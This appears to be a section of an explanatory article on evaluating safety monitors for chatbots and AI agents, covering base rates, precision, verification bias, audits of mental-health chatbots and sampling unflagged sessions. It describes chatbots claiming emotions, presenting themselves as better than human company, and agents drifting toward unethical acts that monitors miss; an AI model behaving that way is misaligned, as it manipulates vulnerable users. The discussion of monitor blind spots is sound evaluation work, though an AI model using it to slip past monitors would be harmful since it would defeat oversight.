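The 13% and the 0.15% are compatible. People who sign up for a mental-health chatbot probably have worse mental health than people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets. The questionnaire also counts passing thoughts, whereas OpenAI's figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent. And everyone who takes the questionnaire answers direct questions, while a monitor can only detect what a user happens to write. Even in the symptomatic Sona group, questionnaires triggered 234 alerts over 30 days, while conversations triggered only 50.

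OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but did not revise those estimates. If 0.15% of users still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, that is about 1.35 million people, a large number despite the low base rate.

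A monitor can look excellent or poor depending on the base rate chosen. In the symptomatic group, a language model read each finished Sona conversation and alerted clinicians to signs of danger. Glasner and colleagues tested this classifier on a separate set of conversations labelled by four experts. It flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and 2 of the 309 without any warning signs, a specificity of 99.4%. If 13% of conversations contained active suicidal thoughts, 96% of its alarms would be correct. If only 0.15% did, about 19% would be correct, with a range of 6% to 43% because of uncertainty in the specificity. The real figure could well be lower still, because the 309 harmless conversations excluded ambiguous ones.

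The base rate also depends on what counts as harm. Clinicians phoned or texted the people in the symptomatic group who had triggered alerts and completed 71 assessments using a short suicide-risk questionnaire. Forty-one were positive, meaning the person reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt. Only one person was having suicidal thoughts at that moment. Among the completed assessments, 58% of alerts were therefore correct if the aim was to find people at some risk, and 1.4% if it was to find people in immediate danger.

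### Users, sessions and messages

A base rate is meaningful only for the unit being counted. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages in a week, and two of them send five messages about suicide each. The share of users in danger is 0.2%, while the share of messages about suicide is 0.02%. The rate for users is ten times higher because one qualifying message is enough for a user to be counted.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot in which 125 adults used an early chatbot for two weeks while a safety classifier monitored the conversations in real time. Ten participants (8%) triggered an alert, once each. The median participant had 7 sessions and 157 exchanges, so the ten alerts amount to roughly 1% of sessions and 0.05% of exchanges.

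Predictions can be badly wrong if the monitor checks messages but the prevalence is measured in users. Take a monitor that checks single messages for signs of psychosis with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. With OpenAI's share of users, 0.07%, the calculation gives 6% true alarms. With the share of messages, 0.01%, which is the correct input, it gives 0.9%. Counting flagged users instead of flagged messages doesn't fix the error, because a person who sends hundreds of messages gives the monitor hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. OpenAI published no share of sessions, so the 0.15% in the calculation for the university is a stand-in. For suicide, OpenAI's two shares also measure different things, since the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure does not.

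### Why F1 scores do not carry over

Many papers summarise a monitor with an F1 score, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. SHIELD's F1 was 61.3% in its test. With the same error rates, F1 would be 18% at a base rate of 1% and about 3% at a base rate of 0.15%.

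*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is one of the few benchmark papers that also calculate what their results would mean at a base rate lower than the test set's. It tests whether a monitor can tell from an agent's early steps, each defensible alone, that the agent is heading for an unethical act. Its 1,000 action sequences come in matched ethical and unethical versions, so half of the cases are positive. On such a set, a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which suggests that it flagged everything. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 0.455, so F1 ranks it below a monitor that flags every case.

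The team then used the Bayes formula above to recompute precision for a base rate of 8%, and several monitors had very different precision at that rate. For example, only 44% of alarms would be true for a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Monitor | F1 on the balanced set | Share of unethical sequences missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% |
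| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.727 | 32% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.627 | 45% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62% | 90% |

Gemma3-27B had the best F1 of these five, but about two in three of its alarms would be false. The Qwen3-8B results are more interesting. The paper concludes that letting models reason before answering makes them worse monitors, and on the balanced set F1 does fall, from 0.727 to 0.627. But F1 recalculated from the recall and precision at 8% rises from about 0.54 to 0.66. For this model, the verdict on reasoning flips with the base rate. (For the larger Qwen3-30B, reasoning is worse at both.)

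The team called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical sequences and at least 70% of its alarms would be true. None of the models in this comparison met both conditions overall. Qwen3-30B without reasoning came closest, missing 27% of unethical sequences with a precision of 89%. GPT-5.4 missed more but raised no false alarms. However, the set has at most 1,000 ethical sequences, and raising no false alarms on 1,000 sequences is still compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 0.4%. If only 0.15% of sequences were unethical, a monitor with that false-positive rate would raise mostly false alarms.

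The 8% is the approximate share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and the team acknowledged using it only because it was the closest available proxy for how often agents misbehave. It is also a poor guide to how common any particular harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, reports shares ranging from 5.93% for sexual content to 0.05% for self-harm in a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Assessing a self-harm monitor at 8% would mean using a base rate 160 times the share in those conversations. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting chatbots' failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in practice, which applies the same correction to the chatbot instead of the monitor.

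Another option is to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Neither measure depends on the base rate, so this is a fairer way to compare monitors, provided that the harmless cases are the same. But the fixed rate has to suit the deployment. Pramod and colleagues, for example, allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. If 1% of transcripts were harmful and a monitor at that limit caught 90% of them, only about 8% of its alarms would be true. An operator can instead base the limit on how many false alarms its staff can investigate. If the university's counsellors can look into 200 false alarms in 100,000 sessions, the limit should be about 0.2%.

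A counsellor would want to know what share of alerts are real, which is what precision measures once it is recomputed for the expected base rate. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can be reported without guessing the base rate. If evaluators publish sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold, readers can calculate precision for any base rate they think realistic.

### Estimating the base rate from the alarms

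An operator who does not know the base rate might try to read it off the monitor's flag rate, the share of sessions that it flags. The flag rate is misleading by itself. With SHIELD's error rates, a chatbot that never harmed anyone would still have a flag rate of 5.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, removes the expected errors. The flag rate is the sum of true and false alarms, π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp), and solving for π gives:

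estimated base rate = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the university's monitor, again with SHIELD's error rates, flags 10,000 of 100,000 sessions. The estimated base rate is then (0.1 − 0.0508) / (0.5938 − 0.0508), or 9.1%.

The correction works tolerably well when harm is common but breaks down when it is rare. If the monitor flags 5,624 sessions, as in the example with a 1% base rate, the formula returns 1%, but only if the specificity is exactly 94.9%. With a specificity of 92.4%, the lower end of SHIELD's interval, the estimate would be −3.8%, which is impossible. With 96.6%, the upper end, it would be 4.0%. Reading more sessions doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the 433 exchanges used to measure specificity. An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity moves the estimate by 0.18 points, which is more than a base rate of 0.15%.

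False alarms could also inflate OpenAI's published shares. OpenAI says that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. It did not publish its detection method's error rates, so nobody outside the company can correct the shares for false alarms. If the method wrongly counted even 1 user in 2,000 (0.05%), a third of the reported 0.15% would be false alarms.

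### How many false alarms are worth tolerating?

People put up with smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast because a missed fire is so much worse. The same reasoning applies to monitors. If missing a real case is *M* times as bad as raising a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising whenever the probability of harm is above 1 / (*M* + 1). At a base rate of 0.15%, SHIELD's error rates produce 57 false alarms for each true one. That is a good trade if the true alarm might prevent a suicide and each false one causes a minute of annoyance. OpenAI similarly argues in its 2025 post that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, as in screening for a rare disease.

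False alarms from a monitor are harder to tolerate than those from a smoke detector, though. A household can check its kitchen in seconds, but checking a monitor's alert often means that a stranger reads a private conversation, and someone has to pay for that work. In the university example at 0.15%, the counsellors would have to review 5,162 alerts to find 89 harmful sessions, which would take about 430 hours at five minutes per alert. A reviewer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

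In the two-week pilot, Graupensperger and colleagues tuned their classifier to miss as little as possible, and a clinician reviewed every alert within two hours. None of the ten alerts met the threshold for a phone call. Five concerned possible self-harm, but in those the participants had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or risk factors such as feeling like a burden, and no suicidal thoughts. This is weak evidence against the classifier, because the researchers had excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, which left very little for it to find. No true alarms in ten is also compatible with a predictive value as high as 31%. Ten alerts were easy to review, but the same rate among 900 million users would mean 72 million transcripts to review every two weeks.

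A true alarm is worth less if nobody can act on it, so fewer false alarms are worth accepting to catch each case. In the symptomatic Sona group, clinicians tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert on average, but they reached only 73 of the 172 people who had triggered one. Staff worked around the clock from Monday to Friday, but 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

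It is less clear how much a false alarm harms the person flagged. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people whom clinicians had contacted after an alert. Several were surprised by the call, and one felt uneasy about giving emergency contacts to an unexpected caller, but participants generally appreciated the attention, including some who had not needed help. Interviews with seven paid volunteers can't show how people who never answered the call felt. An alert can also have much more serious consequences than a phone call. For the one person who reported current suicidal thoughts and a plan, the clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. A police visit after a false alarm could be frightening.

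Setting the threshold for alarms too high also harms people. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses media for children, reported that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the test used a little over a dozen accounts. OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts can take hours to link and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts. It is unclear whether a high threshold was to blame, but every missed alert harms parents who rely on the system.

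Setting a different threshold for each response removes much of the conflict. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can notify a person the user has chosen if the user may be talking about suicide. After an automated flag, a small team of trained people reviews the situation before OpenAI sends any notification, so a false alarm that they recognise takes staff time and some of the user's privacy but does not worry a relative. The formula for *M* suggests how far apart the thresholds should be. If needlessly showing someone a crisis line is a thousandth as bad as missing a real case, it is worth doing when the probability of a real case is 0.1%, and SHIELD's alarms, which are right 1.7% of the time, are more than enough. If a needless police visit is a tenth as bad as missing a real case, the probability has to exceed 9%, so a SHIELD alarm cannot justify one.

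## How can missed cases be counted in real traffic?

An operator that reviews every alert learns what share of them are correct, but not how many harmful sessions its monitor missed. Suppose the university's counsellors review the 5,162 alerts from 100,000 sessions and confirm 89 of them, a positive predictive value of 1.7%. The earlier calculation assumed that the monitor had missed 61 harmful sessions. If it had missed 6, its sensitivity would be 94%, and if it had missed 6,000, its sensitivity would be 1.5%. The counsellors' records would be the same in all three scenarios, because nobody has read the other 94,838 sessions.

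### Verification bias

Sensitivity calculated only from the cases someone has checked is usually too high, because people mostly check what the monitor flagged. Statisticians call this verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some cases, typically the flagged ones, receive a reference label.

The problem is familiar in medicine, where the definitive test is often expensive or invasive. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives an example of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them also had an angiogram, the invasive test used as the reference standard.

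| Scan result | Disease | No disease | No angiogram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the patients who had an angiogram, the scan had flagged 195 of the 200 with the disease, an apparent sensitivity of 97.5%. But doctors had checked 30% of the positive scans with angiograms and only 3.5% of the negative ones. The standard correction takes the disease rate among the checked scans in each group and applies it to the whole group. Disease was present in 195 of the 427 checked positives, which suggests about 650 cases among all 1,423 positives. It was present in 5 of the 44 checked negatives, which suggests about 144 cases among all 1,265 negatives. The corrected sensitivity is 650 out of 794, or 82%.

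The scaling works only if, among patients with the same scan result, doctors were no more likely to check the sicker ones. Arifin and Yusof also demonstrate a method that allows for such a preference, and it gives a sensitivity of 71%. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on five patients who had a negative scan and a diseased artery.

An operator that reviews only alarms has no sample of unflagged runs from which to estimate how many harmful ones its monitor missed. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from monitors of AI agents and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were false, depending on the monitor and the dataset. Such figures help in planning reviewers' workload, but a monitor whose alarms are false half the time could be catching nearly all harmful runs or hardly any. Retraining a monitor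 only on reviewed alarms may reduce its false alarms, but it adds no labels from the cases the monitor missed.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash sessions

*Beyond Simulations* looked for missed cases in real traffic. It sampled 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes the chatbot Ash, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

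The monitor was Ash's independent classifier for suicide and self-injury. To find cases it had missed, the team ran an LLM judge on every session four times. If the judge flagged a session that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it and a third settled disagreements. They decided whether the user had expressed suicidal thoughts or self-injury and, if so, whether Ash itself had offered crisis resources.

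| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier, read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

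In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, Ash gave the user a crisis line even though the classifier had not flagged them. The three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" as the session ended. Another promised to contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning resources, which the user had received a week earlier and received again three days afterwards. The paper describes the three as more "edge cases" than true false negatives. That may be fair clinically, but all three meet the audit's own definition of a failure, and reclassifying failures after finding them tends to make an audit's results look better.

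The judge's flagging rule changed between the batches because September's false positives had overwhelmed the clinicians. The stricter rule saved them work, and they confirmed 51% of the sessions they read in December, compared with 16% in September. But it also stopped sending them sessions that the judge flagged in only one or two of its four runs, which they had received in September. Ash may have handled every December case correctly, or the stricter rule may have kept its failures from reaching the clinicians.

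The judge was also not fully independent of the classifier. Its prompt included a statement in one place that the detection system may or may not have flagged the session, and in another that the system had not flagged it, which could have biased the judge toward finding nothing. Both the judge and the classifier's final stage are language models, so they may miss the same things.

### The same three failures as four percentages

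The headline depends on what the team divides the three failures by.

| Denominator | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled sessions | 3 / 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Sessions that the judge flagged | 3 / 800 | 0.38% |
| Known cases, if all 456 the classifier caught were real | 3 / 536 | 0.56% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3 / 80 | 3.75% |

The 0.015% rate is low mainly because most people who open Ash don't mention suicide or self-injury. Even a chatbot that failed everyone in danger would have a low rate if few of its users were in danger. The 0.38% rate is more relevant to a user at risk, but its denominator still includes 264 sessions in which clinicians found no risk.

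None of these rates is the classifier's own sensitivity, which depends on how many of the 456 sessions flagged by both it and the judge were real cases. No clinician reviewed those sessions as part of the audit. If all of them were real, the classifier caught 456 of 536 known cases, or 85%. If only half were real, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%. So it caught at most 85% of the cases the judge noticed. Across all sessions, its sensitivity could be lower, because both systems missed some cases, or in principle higher, because the classifier may have caught cases that the judge missed.

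The first version of the paper described 0.38% as a lower bound on the false-negative rate, because clinicians had read only the sessions that the judge had flagged and nobody had checked the other 19,200.

### What 600 random conversations add

A revised version of the paper fills part of that gap. The team drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who did not know the judge's or the classifier's decisions. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six conversations. Under the stricter December rule, the judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

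The revision reports a sensitivity of 100% for the judge, with a 95% interval from 54% to 100%. However, the judge is the team's auditing tool, not the classifier that protects users during a conversation. The revision also now describes the 0.38% more accurately, as a rate within the audit's own pipeline.

For the whole system, the team gives an upper bound instead of a sensitivity. Clinicians found no conversation in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. If the true share of such failures among all conversations is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the largest *p* for which that chance is still at least 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

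*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. With 600 conversations it gives 0.5%. (The confidence intervals earlier allow 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one, which would make the bound about 3.7/*n*, or 0.6%.)

A failure rate below 0.5% sounds reassuring, but this is a share of all conversations and not of the dangerous ones. If *u* is the upper bound on misses among all conversations and π is the base rate, then

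sensitivity ≥ 1 − *u*/π

With six cases in 600, the base rate is about 1%, so a bound of 0.5% guarantees only that the system helps at least half of the users at risk. At a base rate of 0.15%, the bound is larger than the base rate and guarantees nothing. A random sample of 600 sessions would then contain 0.9 cases on average. It would contain none 41% of the time, and in those samples a system that had missed every case would get a perfect result. To show that the system misses fewer than 10% of cases at that base rate, clinicians would have to read 20,000 random sessions and find no misses.

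The revision acknowledges much of this, warning that the random sample may not detect rare but serious kinds of miss. For example, a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions would have had a 91% chance of including none of the three known failures.

The random sample is more informative about the classifier. Six cases in 600 suggest about 200 in the full 20,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 75 to 430. Across both batches, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. If all 456 sessions that the judge and classifier agreed on were also real cases, there would be at least 536, which is above that interval. Either many of the 456 were false alarms, or clinicians applied a stricter standard when they read without seeing any verdicts, which is possible because they can disagree over borderline cases. Given the 80 missed cases, the classifier's sensitivity was at most 60%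 if there were 200 real cases in total and at most 81% if there were 430, so the 85% estimate is probably too high.

### Sampling the sessions that nobody flagged

Random sampling needs no judge and no assumptions about how the cases were chosen, but it requires a lot of reading when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.15%, counsellors would have to read about 48,000 random sessions to find 72 cases, the minimum needed to support a lower limit of 95% on the monitor's sensitivity even if it catches every one. At five minutes per session, that would take 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person, and almost all of the conversations would be from people who were in no danger. A sample of 48,000 sessions would also contain fewer than 72 cases nearly half the time, so the university would need about 58,000 for a 95% chance of finding enough.

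Estimating a rare miss rate precisely requires even more sessions. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives about 100/*P* as the number of random draws needed to estimate a probability *P* with 10% relative error. That many draws should yield about 100 events, and a count of 100 has a standard error of about 10. If a monitor misses a tenth of cases at a base rate of 0.15%, misses make up 0.015% of sessions, so estimating their rate with 10% relative error requires about 670,000 randomly drawn sessions.

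The university can save some of this work, because its counsellors already read every flagged session and so know the number of true alarms exactly. They need to sample only from the unflagged ones. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out this design for algorithms that search health records for a diagnosis. Let *a* be the number of true alarms, *N* the number of unflagged sessions, *m* the number of those that reviewers read, and *c* the number of misses they find. Each session in the sample stands for *N*/*m* sessions, so

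estimated sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c* × *N*/*m*)

In simulations, Tang and colleagues compared this weighted estimate with a naive one that treats the reviewed records as if they were the whole set. The naive estimate was too high by 13 percentage points on average, and the weighted one by about half a point.

The weighted estimate can still be badly wrong if the sample is small. Suppose 61 of the 94,838 unflagged sessions are misses, the true sensitivity is 59%, and the university's counsellors read a sample of 600 unflagged sessions. In 68% of such samples they would find no misses and estimate the sensitivity at 100%. In 26% they would find one, count it as 158, and estimate the sensitivity at 36%. No sample of this size could give an estimate near 59%, and the average estimate over many samples would be 79%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same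 upward bias in estimates of how many relevant documents a search has found. In its example, the true recall is 25% and the average estimate is 31%. The bias grows as relevant documents become rarer, samples smaller and recall lower, so it is a particular problem when checking a weak monitor for a rare harm.

When a sample contains no misses, the total number of misses should therefore be estimated as an interval. For the upper limit, Tang and colleagues use the largest total that would still produce a sample with no misses at least 2.5% of the time. For a sample of 600 sessions drawn from 94,838, that limit is about 580 misses. With 89 true alarms, the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 13%.

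Tang and colleagues also tried the method on real records, using an algorithm that detects whether breast cancer has returned. Medical reviewers had read every patient's chart, so the team knew which patients' cancer had returned. Within three years of diagnosis, cancer had returned in 108 of 2,503 patients, and the algorithm had found 63% of them. The team then simulated reviewing only the flagged charts and 125 random others, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates of the share found averaged 66%, but the middle 95% ran from 45% to 87%.

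Reporting only the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are harmless, is misleading. In the same data, it was 98.3% for an algorithm that missed more than a third of recurrences. In the university example, it would be 99.94% even though the monitor misses 41% of the harmful sessions. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.85% on the same sessions.

An LLM judge can greatly reduce the number of sessions people must read to find cases, as in the Ash audit. If the judge flagged every real case and, as in the random sample, 5 in 594 of the others, counsellors would have to read about 475 of the 48,000 sessions to find the 72 cases, which would take 40 hours instead of 4,000. The benefit depends on the judge's sensitivity, which could be as low as 54% on the evidence of six cases. It depends even more on the judge and the monitor missing different cases. For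 example, if the monitor catches 89 of 150 harmful sessions, the judge finds another 31, and neither recognises the language in the other 30, the monitor appears to have caught 89 of 120, or 74%, when it really caught 59%. Finding the other 30 requires someone to read sessions that both systems passed.

### Sampling by the monitor's score

Many monitors score each session, and a session just under the alarm threshold is more likely to be a miss than one with a very low score. Reviewers can therefore read a larger share of the higher-scoring sessions below the threshold, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. Inverse-probability weighting does this by counting each miss as one divided by its chance of selection. For example, if reviewers read one in four sessions from a group, each miss they find there counts as four.

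Suppose 45 of the university monitor's 61 misses are among the 4,838 sessions that scored just below the threshold, and the other 16 are among the remaining 90,000. The counsellors have time to read 5,000 unflagged sessions. The table compares three ways to divide those 5,000 between the two groups.

| Plan | Read near the threshold | Read elsewhere | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total (true total 61) |
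|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 255 | 4,745 | 3 | 33 |
| Mostly near the threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 37 | 38 |
| Balanced | 1,400 | 3,600 | 14 | 22 |

Reading mostly sessions near the threshold finds by far the most misses, so it is the best plan for helping those users or collecting examples for retraining. But it gives the worst estimate of the total number of misses. Each of the 1,000 sessions from elsewhere represents 90, so a single miss among them would add 90 to the estimate, and the counsellors would usually find none.

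The balanced plan follows a rule from survey statistics of sampling each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For a rare event with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or roughly √*p*. In this example, misses are about 52 times as common near the threshold as elsewhere, so a session there should be about seven times as likely to be read. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski, 2026) describes SUPG, a database search method that uses the same principle. SUPG sends records to an expensive model with probability proportional to the square root of a cheap model's score, weights the results, and uses them to set a threshold that meets a recall target with high probability.

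The benefit of weighted sampling depends on how well the score separates misses from harmless sessions. Liskowski points out that cheap models' scores are often poor estimates of the true probability, which makes the weights less efficient. For the breast cancer algorithm, Tang and colleagues calculated that even an ideal allocation, based on full knowledge of where the misses were, would have reduced the standard error by only 4% to 10%. In practice, reviewers must estimate the allocation from a small first sample, and this adaptive version did not consistently beat simple random sampling. Weighted sampling also helps least with the misses that matter most. If a monitor can't interpret a user's wording, it gives the session a low score, and weighted sampling selects low-scoring sessions least often.

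A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every session has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The first Ash audit did not meet this condition because clinicians saw only sessions that the judge had flagged, and weighting cannot correct for leaving out all the others. The team could have scored each session from 0 to 4 by how many of the judge's four runs flagged it, then sent clinicians a random sample of the sessions at every score, including 0.

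### Planting test cases in live traffic

An operator can also insert harmful conversations into the traffic and count how many the monitor flags. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The university could plant 72 conversations over a few months. If each took half an hour to write, writing them all would take 36 hours. The counsellors would know which conversations were planted, so they could check exactly which ones the monitor had missed.

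Planted cases test more than the same conversations would in a laboratory, because they pass through every step between the user and the alert. They can reveal that the app cuts off long messages before the monitor reads them, that someone has changed the threshold, or that the monitor is down. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how much the route can matter, since a guard contributed nothing when harmful requests arrived through a channel it could not read. If the alerts reach the duty counsellor without being labelled as tests, they also test her, including whether she still reads carefully after dozens of false alarms.

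The operator has to give each planted case a hidden marker that the monitor can't see, so that nobody calls the police to a fictitious student's address and the planted cases don't inflate the estimated base rate. Unlabelled cases also take up time that the counsellor could have spent on real students, which limits how many the operator can reasonably plant.

More seriously, invented conversations only test for dangers that someone has already thought of. One Ash user had devised a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk, with black meaning "intensely thinking of it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, though Ash itself interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A counsellor writing test cases would probably not think of a code like this. Once reviewers have found such a conversation,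 however, they can rewrite it without identifying details and plant versions of it to check whether the monitor's next update catches them.

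## What counts as harm, and who labels it?

A monitor's sensitivity can only be measured on sessions that someone has labeled harmful or harmless. A label can record what the user disclosed, what the AI did, whether the AI broke a policy, or whether someone came to harm. Published validations use the first three kinds of label, often calling them all "harmful", but not the fourth.

### One session, four labels

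Suppose a student tells her university's chatbot that she has started cutting herself again. The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line. It then tells her that it feels sad whenever she logs off and that it understands her better than her friends do. The university's policy requires the chatbot to give the crisis line number after any mention of self-harm, but has no rule about it expressing affection. A counsellor calls the student a week later and learns that she hasn't hurt herself since.

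The session is positive if the label records either disclosure or worrying chatbot behaviour. It is negative if the label records a breach of policy, because the chatbot gave the number, or if it records injury. A monitor that flags this session is therefore right under only two of the four definitions.

The same thing happens to the totals. Suppose the monitor mostly reacts to talk of self-harm and flags 50 of 1,000 sessions.

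| What the label records | Positive sessions | Of these, flagged | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student mentioned self-harm | 40 | 38 | 95% | 76% |
| The chatbot claimed feelings or ran down human company | 60 | 12 | 20% | 24% |
| The chatbot broke the crisis-line rule | 10 | 8 | 80% | 16% |
| The student injured herself within a week | 8 | 5 | 63% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but all four rows describe one monitor and the same 50 alarms. ASTRA's real results show the same pattern, since it detected users' thoughts of self-harm far better than it detected the chatbot's poor responses to them. So if one product has a sensitivity of 95% and another has 60%, we can't use those figures to rank them unless both sets of labels record the same thing.

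Policy labels also change when the policy does. If the university adds a rule against claiming feelings, the monitor's sensitivity to policy breaches drops immediately, although neither the monitor nor the traffic has changed.

### Labelling what the chatbot did

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft make the most developed case for labelling the AI's behaviour. Psychological harm depends on the user's circumstances and may take many conversations to appear, so they propose detecting risk factors in individual replies and adding them up over time. Replies are observable, and the developer can change them. Labelling replies also lets annotators read less of what users wrote about themselves.

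The eight behaviours chosen each have a plausible route to harm and a definition narrow enough that one reply is enough to tell whether the behaviour occurred. In four of them, the model falsely claims to be conscious, to have a body, to have emotions, or to be a person with a life history. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the model's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree regardless of the evidence, or helps the user spy on someone. The definitions have exceptions, so "I'm happy to help" does not count as claiming emotions, but "I miss you" does.

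The team generated 1,000 test prompts and scenarios for each behaviour and ran them mainly on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. This produced 47,062 usable replies. Each reply received a separate label for nearly every behaviour, for a total of 373,873 labels. A model from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 line judged each reply three times per behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. A DeepSeek model did this for privacy violations because OpenAI's model did not reliably return a verdict on them. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive, while the three verdicts were split for 13.2%.

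One human annotator labelled 2,959 pairs from 644 replies, which the team selected to include enough positives. The judge's labels matched the annotator's on 92.4% of the pairs, and on 83.1% to 98.9% for individual behaviours. About 30% of the human-labelled replies served as the final test. The scores below are averages over the eight behaviours, weighted equally.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
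|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LLM judge on every pair | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

In the cascade, the linear classifiers screen every reply and send only the suspicious pairs to the judge. This cut judge calls by 73%. The cascade raises a flag only if both stages flag a pair, so it can't catch anything the judge would miss. Its recall is only slightly below the judge's. If the screen had missed a tenth of the positives independently of the judge, recall would have fallen to about 0.70. The two stages therefore probably miss many of the same replies, which would be unsurprising because the screen was trained on the judge's labels.

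The test covers eight behaviours with only about 190 replies, and some behaviours have few positives, so a handful of different verdicts could reverse the ranking of the cascade and the judge. Every detector did worst on claims of emotion, with an F1 between 0.53 and 0.58.

The team then tested the detectors on conversations that other researchers had collected. DelusionEval contains people's own chats with language models in which delusion-linked behaviour appeared. AICompanionBench contains excerpts from Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit, and WildChat is a broad collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

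| Dataset | Replies | Replies the cascade flagged | Precision of the cascade's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelusionEval, public part | 177 | not reported | 97% |
| DelusionEval, restricted part | 6,237 | 14.9% | not measured |
| AICompanionBench | 7,637 | shown only in a chart | 76% |
| WildChat | 10,066 | 1.5% | not measured |

The 76% comes from a weighted sample of 100 flagged pairs and has a wide uncertainty interval. The linear classifiers alone reached 38% on the same material. The WildChat figure looks like an error, since the paper gives the judge's flag rate there as 0.4%, and a cascade that flags only what the judge also flags can't flag nearly four times as much as the judge. The two figures may have been swapped.

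None of these datasets has labels for the eight behaviours, and the annotator read only flagged pairs, so the tests don't measure recall on real conversations. Recall might be poor on role-play, which the team left out of the training data. On Replika excerpts, the LLM judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a body, mostly because of stage directions between asterisks. Either the trained classifiers miss a real form of the behaviour or the judge wrongly flags fiction, and nobody has done the annotation needed to tell which.

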